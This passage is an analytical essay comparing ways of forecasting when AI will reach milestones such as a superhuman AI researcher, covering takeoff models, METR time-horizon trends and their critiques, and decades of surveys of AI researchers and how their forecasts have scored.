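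The models may also leave out some delays. Until August, the AI Futures Model let a company benefit from a new method without first spending time training a model with it. Adding the training runs reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson's interactive model also seems to update its largest training run continuously. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted his group's model less on takeoff than on dates, and did not expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within a year.

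The November update nevertheless moved a long way. Its simplest methods and its full model gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
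| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. But these methods rely heavily on one company's data, and the first method treats an uncertain measurement as exact. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and a noisy study then finds that result, the best estimate usually lies between the model's prediction and the study's finding. Keeping only the simulations that match the study gives too little weight to the low probability the model originally assigned.

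The forecasters' repeated changes of mind are not a good reason to dismiss the result. In 2025 they moved their dates later, largely because they expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and that help now appears to be larger than they thought. They calculate that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the AI Futures Project estimated in July that measurable progress overall was moving at only about 75% of the scenario's pace.

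### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August, the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The documentation for earlier forecasts implied that the forecasters had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some had assumed there would be none.

This became a practical problem on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed a pretraining run by about six weeks. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model:

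| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

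*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and estimates that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. While they wait, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses broadly agree, but both use the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

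Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. If companies do slow down and it still arrives in time, the forecaster can reasonably claim to have been right, since it would presumably have arrived even sooner otherwise. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster can say that the forecast no longer counts because the condition failed. Only successes would then count, so the forecaster would score best by saying 100%.

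One could instead extend the deadline by the length of the delay. For the 14-day wait, that would move it from the end of 2027 to the middle of January 2028. But the size of that correction comes from the model whose forecast is being tested. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, it is probably also wrong about how much a waiting period slows research down. The correction also gets larger and less certain if several companies slow down at once, or if they keep their best models from their own researchers without announcing it.

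Near-term forecasts of acceleration largely avoid this problem. The August model gave a 4% probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and the date for checking that forecast arrived before Anthropic announced any delay. If the speed-up did reach 1.7-fold, the forecast gets a logarithmic score of 3.2 (lower is better), compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%. If the true figure was 1.3, the 4% forecast was a good one.

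## Extending trends in what AI can do

Takeoff models rely on guesses about quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly research ideas get harder to find. A forecaster can avoid most of these guesses by plotting what AI could do at each date and extending the line, as METR did with time horizons in March 2025.

### From task times to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five show the range:

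| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

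METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, and outside professionals attempted most of the rest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. Each AI agent tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

METR then fits each agent's curve of success against human time. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of that curve,

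80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so β was about 1. On that curve, its chance of completing a four-hour task was about 20%.

The logarithm of the time humans needed for a task accounted for about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded at it. Tasks of the same length still differed a lot in difficulty, and a set of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

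### The March 2025 forecast

The best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings, or nearly five years, short of that. The forecast date depended far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Halving o1's horizon would have delayed it by only seven months, but a doubling time twice as long would have delayed it by another 4.8 years.

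Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was late 2029, with an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. The range accounted for noise in the past data but not for the possibility that the trend would change. There were already signs of a change, since horizons had doubled every 104 days among models from 2024. They had much less confidence in this faster trend because it was based on so few models, but they calculated that, if it continued, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027 or early 2028.

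The table extends each rate from one hour in March 2025 to November 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days | Slow end of the 95% range for 2019–2025 | 5 hours |
| 7 months | Main trend | 7 hours |
| 171 days | Fast end of the 95% range | 12 hours |
| 104 days | Models from 2024 only | 58 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is nearly four times the main forecast and more than double the fast end of its range, although extending the trend from 2024 alone would have given a figure that was too high by a factor of two. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months.

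The comparison is imperfect because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If these are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, the old set would have given a longer horizon, and the forecast was even further off. If they are easier for AI, some of the apparent growth comes from the change of tasks. But the new tasks would have to inflate horizons almost fourfold for the result on the old set to be seven hours.

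METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour to 47 hours, not 27. The harder tasks may have lowered the measured horizons, or growth may have been slower in 2025 than it is now.

Results from before METR changed its tasks also show faster growth. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The horizon had doubled every four months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier. This comparison covers only two models, but the change in tasks cannot explain the faster growth.

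Errors in the human times probably don't explain it either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty in each task's length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them unusually fast. That would make the latest models' horizons look too short and their growth too slow.

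If 27 hours is about right, the horizon would reach 167 hours by mid-2028, before the original 80% range begins, even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. That prediction looks good so far, since METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI.

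### Why progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the faster growth was specific to METR's tasks. It used four measures: the 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked each against the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

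Progress on the first three measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted each of them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML V2 had not accelerated, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Reinforcement learning may explain why Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures but not in WeirdML V2. Companies can reward a model automatically when its program runs or its answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and the three measures consist mostly of such tasks. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. If this explanation is right, forecasters shouldn't expect the same acceleration in work that is hard to mark. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data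 from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

Companies also began letting models use much more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the data don't show how much of the growth came from training and how much from longer reasoning. This matters for forecasts because either source could run out. Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026.

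A third possibility is that progress follows a smooth, steepening curve, perhaps because AI increasingly helps with AI research. Several such curves fitted the data almost as well as the two straight lines. They give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2030, by which time one of them, a hyperbola, may have reached infinity.

### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

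The choice of curve became the main dispute over the model that supported *AI 2027*. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI system that the company could run, with 5% of its computing power, as 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

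Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extended the 80% horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's kind of task, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, a 45% chance that each would be 10% shorter than the last, and a 10% chance that they would lengthen. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The method then added time for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and shortened the result to account for AI speeding up research.

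If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

However large n is, this never exceeds 10T, or 45 months when T is 4.5, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The table gives the months needed under each curve, before the other adjustments and assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
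|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 37 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The difference adds more than two years with a constant doubling time, but only eight months with the faster curve.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this shape largely determined the answer. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed the 10% figure without any uncertainty. If they had chosen 5%, the horizon would have become infinite in late 2032 instead.

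The past data could not justify the choice of curve. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months for that year.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. They then added the months needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program never used it. The program used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, with ranges quite different from the curve's.

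The method also gave very different answers depending on who used it. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, by forecasters at the company FutureSearch, gave a median of January 2032, while Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. They disagreed, for example, about how much progress it would take to get from AI that works with ready-made feedback to AI that can work without it. FutureSearch allowed about 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland six months and Jurkovic three.

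Titotal also found errors in a graph that accompanied the scenario. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15, and its caption said each doubling was 15% easier, though the model used 10%. The curve hadn't come from the model. Lifland had meant it as a rough illustration, and he agreed it was unrepresentative after comparing it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

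Comparing results with the graph therefore did not test the forecast itself. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter there took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But the model's central values and faster curve would have given a horizon of only about an hour at the end of 2025, before any speed-up from AI.

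In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project conceded some of the criticism. The most serious mistake was a bug in how the program estimated how much AI speeds up research. If AI speeds up progress 1.1-fold now and 8.5-fold when the superhuman coder arrives, the program should have used a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but it used 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by nine months. After all the corrections, including some from another critic and some from the group itself, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

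They kept the faster-than-exponential curve and wished they had given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. They also expected very long tasks to rely on the same few skills, such as planning, so two-year projects would be only a little harder for an AI that had learned to do year-long ones. Titotal doubted this because there are far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

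The argument about infinity is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to steepen or by how much, and the 10% figure remains a guess. METR's latest result isn't precise enough to show which curve is right. Starting from a 50% horizon of one hour in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 22 hours by November 2026, and the faster curve gives 48. METR measured 27 hours, which is closer to 22, but the uncertainty about the new tasks is large enough to cover both figures.

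More broadly, Titotal argued that people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little support. AI Futures Project replied that anyone choosing a career already relies on some forecast of AI, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but the first version of the model gave readers a false idea of how much of its forecast came from data.

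### Objections to the scale

METR's tasks are a poor sample of the world's knowledge work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of that work. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, changing surroundings and irreversible mistakes. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

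The people METR timed were also new to each project. On five real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio applied generally, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the project 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

If either problem shrank every horizon by the same factor, it would not ruin a forecast of the growth rate. In the 2025 study, models improved about as much on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed.

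Naam thinks the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work is growing. In his comparison of the same models, the 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure from work inside the company and 41 times Google's. At METR's current doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. But between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would mean the delay is getting longer. Naam has only a few months of data from one company, whose staff may also have given better models harder work. If the pattern continues, it will be the strongest evidence against using benchmark trends to predict when work will be automated.

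The time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability had almost the same doubling time from 2019 to early 2025, but they don't always grow at the same rate. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose from 59 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 15 to 25. If today's 80% horizon is between a fifth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks of roughly five to seven hours with 80% reliability. An 80% success rate is still too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

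Benchmarks have few long tasks because timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. When a model can do nearly every task in a benchmark, its measured time horizon depends on a handful of the hardest ones, and a few lucky successes can change it by hours.

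A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons rose through most of that 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. This may explain part of the rapid growth METR saw in 2024, but not the growth since, because the best horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

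In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more general objection that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another or whether progress is accelerating. One point on a benchmark can be a trivial improvement or a huge one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and we cannot tell from the data which is the better measure of ability.

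This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI in general is speeding up. It matters less for a forecast of when the horizon will reach 167 hours, because the date is the same on either scale. Forecasters run into difficulty when they have to say what an AI with a 167-hour horizon could do, as the gap between Lifland's ten years and Jurkovic's six weeks shows.

### Benchmarks and full automation

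Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize, doubts that benchmark gains bring full automation much closer. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra, Erdil gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Cotra gave 13. In 2025, he expected AI to automate remote work completely around 2045.

Erdil starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Mathematics and programming seem like the height of intelligence because people are bad at them. Abilities that evolved over a much longer time, such as perception, common sense and pursuing a goal through months of distractions, may take far more computing power to reproduce. Few benchmarks measure these abilities because they are hard to specify and score. Each time AI masters a test that once seemed to require general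 intelligence, people discover which other abilities a real job needs.

If AI needs 2 years to master coding and 20 to master everything else that jobs require, halving the time for coding would not bring full automation any closer. In that case, rapid growth in METR's time horizons is compatible with full automation arriving in the 2040s.

Recent results support part of this. Hong found that the models at the top of Epoch AI's index failed its tests of ordinary staff work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Models are also improving at such work, but nobody has tracked this for long enough to know whether they will catch up in two years or twenty.

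Forecasters disagree mainly over whether automated coding would help AI acquire the other abilities. Takeoff modellers think it would, by speeding up all of AI research. Erdil expects progress to depend more on computing power, data and real-world experience, which faster coding cannot supply. The apparent doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress is evidence for the takeoff modellers' view. But METR measured that pace mainly with an index of benchmarks, so the doubling may reflect faster progress only on the kinds of task that Erdil thinks matter least.

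## Surveys of AI researchers

Erdil and Cotra both know the field well but disagree by decades. One response is to ask many researchers and take the median answer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group updated until 2024, covers 20 surveys about human-level AI. The surveys' median dates for a 50% chance of it range from 2035 to 2074.

The early surveys were small polls, mostly at conferences. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on 35 forms collected at a conference in Oxford. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, as well as votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. The large surveys began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes that year's survey of people who had published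 at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a separate survey of a similar group in 2019. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds.

| Year | Survey | Answers | What the AI must do | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | AI@50 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 |
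| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 |
| 2011 | Oxford conference | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | Do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 296 | Reach human level | 2039 | 2059 |
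| 2022 | AI Impacts | 461 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 1,714 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That question was about what companies should do, so it gives no date to add to the table.

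### Who answered and what they expected

People who attend a conference on building AGI probably expect it sooner than most, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Müller and Bostrom's poll gives some idea of the size of this difference, since respondents from a similar conference gave a median of 2040, while the other three groups gave medians of 2048 to 2050.

The voters at AI@50 were far more sceptical. Of the 123 votes, 41% were for "more than 50 years" and another 41% for "never". But AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's concerns that many voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question included consciousness.

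Some early polls also asked how AI would arrive, which we can now check. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick the approaches that would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Developers later built language models mainly by combining those last three, each of which most respondents had left out.

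The AGI-09 group underestimated how much funding would help. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most of the 21 participants did not expect an extra $100 billion a year to help much. Several thought it would slow progress, because researchers would spend their time on fundraising and administration. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Much of the progress since then has come from companies spending more on computing.

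### The dates that have passed

Three of the 10% dates in the table have passed: 2020 for AGI-09, 2022 for Müller and Bostrom, and 2025 for the 2016 survey. None of the three events happened by its date. The AGI-09 organisers told participants who asked about the Turing test to assume it lasted an hour, which is much harder than the five-minute test GPT-4.5 passed in 2025.

When an event given a 10% chance by a certain date has not happened by then, that is weak evidence against the forecast, and three such results are not much stronger. If the three events were unrelated, the results would shift the odds by 1/0.9³, or 1.4 to 1, towards a forecast that had given them almost no chance. But the events are so similar that they would usually happen or fail to happen together, so the true figure is closer to 1.1 to 1. It would take about 25 unrelated dates, all passing without the event, to favour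 a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by 10 to 1.

Michie's poll from the early 1970s is the only one whose median date has passed. The median respondent expected human-level AI in about 50 years, around 2022. That was too early, but if AI reaches human level in the early 2030s, the forecast will have been off by only about ten years in sixty. AI Impacts notes that Michie's respondents put human-level AI further away than later respondents did, which doesn't fit the early researchers' reputation for wild optimism.

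The AGI-09 group also dated several milestones, with medians of 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grader, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably work of that quality, came 19 years before the median date, while Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on a long Turing test is still open. One participant had argued that the science might come first, because a machine that passes as human must also fake human irrationality and imperfection.

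### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the common joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (34%) and 39% of the non-expert ones said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and often chose dates in that range. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12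 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published data had no column for expertise. The comparison had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were therefore in both groups.

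Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The data are sparse, but they don't support the claim that expertise makes no difference. A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, also on AI Impacts' list, found a large difference in the opposite direction, with a median of 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts.

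Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. Sotala's reasons were that the experts' predictions contradicted each other, many had already failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise in this subject is hard to develop. The failed predictions are good evidence for the conclusion, but the contradictions are weaker evidence because Armstrong had treated forecasts of slightly subhuman AI and of superintelligence as forecasts of the same thing. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in AI Impacts' collection came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

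Repeated surveys provide a better test of whether AI always seems the same distance away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. Muehlhauser thought in 2016 that the median date had been getting later by roughly a year every year. He suggested that people with no real idea pick something between 10 and 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident.

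### Scoring the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Because of the one-year definition, Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and counted tasks that AI had done by a year after that.

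Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks. The forecasts implied about nine. The individual probabilities were sensible too:

| Median respondent's probability | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The respondents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.26. When Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first. However, Levermore did only one shuffle, and another could give a different score.

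An earlier version of the analysis gives a score of 0.21 instead of 0.19. Scoring Levermore's published table by the method he describes also gives 0.21. This small difference affects how the respondents compare with a baseline. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. The respondents did 12% better than that baseline if their score was 0.19, but only 2% better if it was 0.21.

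This is a demanding baseline, since nobody knew the total in 2016. Levermore's method also puts the respondents at a disadvantage. If they gave a task a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, he scored the forecast as 10%, although they presumably thought the chance had grown a little by then. "Fairly accurate" is a reasonable description of the result, but it is based on only 32 tasks and some debatable verdicts. For example, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games in 2020, but Levermore counted beating professionals at all Atari games as unachieved. His 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15.

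### The tasks in 2026

The median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed by August 2026. A new overall score would require judging each one again. The table covers six tasks for which the evidence is fairly clear or the forecast was plainly late.

| Task | Median date from 2016 | February 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not achieved | At least two years late |
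| Fold laundry as well as people | Early 2022 | Not achieved | At least a year late |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | 2023 | Not achieved | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam with essays in March 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Achieved | At least three years early |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Not achieved | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025; the best human had 90 |
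| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Not achieved | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the task also includes choosing the theorems |

In 2023 Levermore found that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding, and behind them in games and robotics. The largest error is now in mathematics, where the Putnam result came about 26 years earlier than forecast. The average forecast looked good in 2023 partly because there were errors in both directions, and moving every date earlier would have improved some forecasts and made others worse.

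Later respondents also failed to foresee the progress in mathematics. In October 2023 they expected it to take more than ten years for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. That forecast was also too late, since the models ran their own training experiments in Epoch AI's October test.

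Comparing the surveys over time can make researchers look more pessimistic than they were. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts fits a curve that begins at the time of the survey, so every median date must fall after it. A task that researchers had expected by 2019 could only get a later date in these surveys, even if AI had achieved it on time. For example, AI Impacts still asked about poker in 2023, although Levermore had counted it as achieved.

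### The same question asked differently

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A consistent person would describe the same curve either way. The 2023 respondents did not:

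| Question in October 2023 | Years away |
|---|---|
| HLMI, when asked for the year with a 50% chance | 17 |
| Human level in the respondent's own field, extrapolated from past progress | 19 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| HLMI, when asked for the chance by fixed years | 34 |
| Automation of every occupation | 93 |

The familiar date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups, one that said about 2040 and another that said about 2057. Answers in the 2016 survey also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% gave a date 40 years away, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. When a question lists time spans that include "50 years", respondents may infer that late dates are reasonable.

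The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two versions for ten of them and found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to justify. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the automation of all occupations should come no later than HLMI. Yet in all three of AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for full automation was more than sixty years after the median date for HLMI. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

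Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The other question came after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and one asking for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have read "task" as something short and self-contained, despite the word "every".

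The voters at AI@50 were inconsistent in a similar way. While 41% said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only 21% of those who answered another question said that we would never understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought.

Estimates extrapolated from past progress have also varied widely. Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their fields had come towards human level in 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. In fields not already at human level, all but one of the answers were below 10%, which implies that reaching it would take more than 200 years at a constant pace. AI Impacts used a similar method in a much larger survey and got 19 years. Progress had sped up between the two surveys, but the results are too far apart to give much confidence in either.

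### Thirteen years earlier in one year

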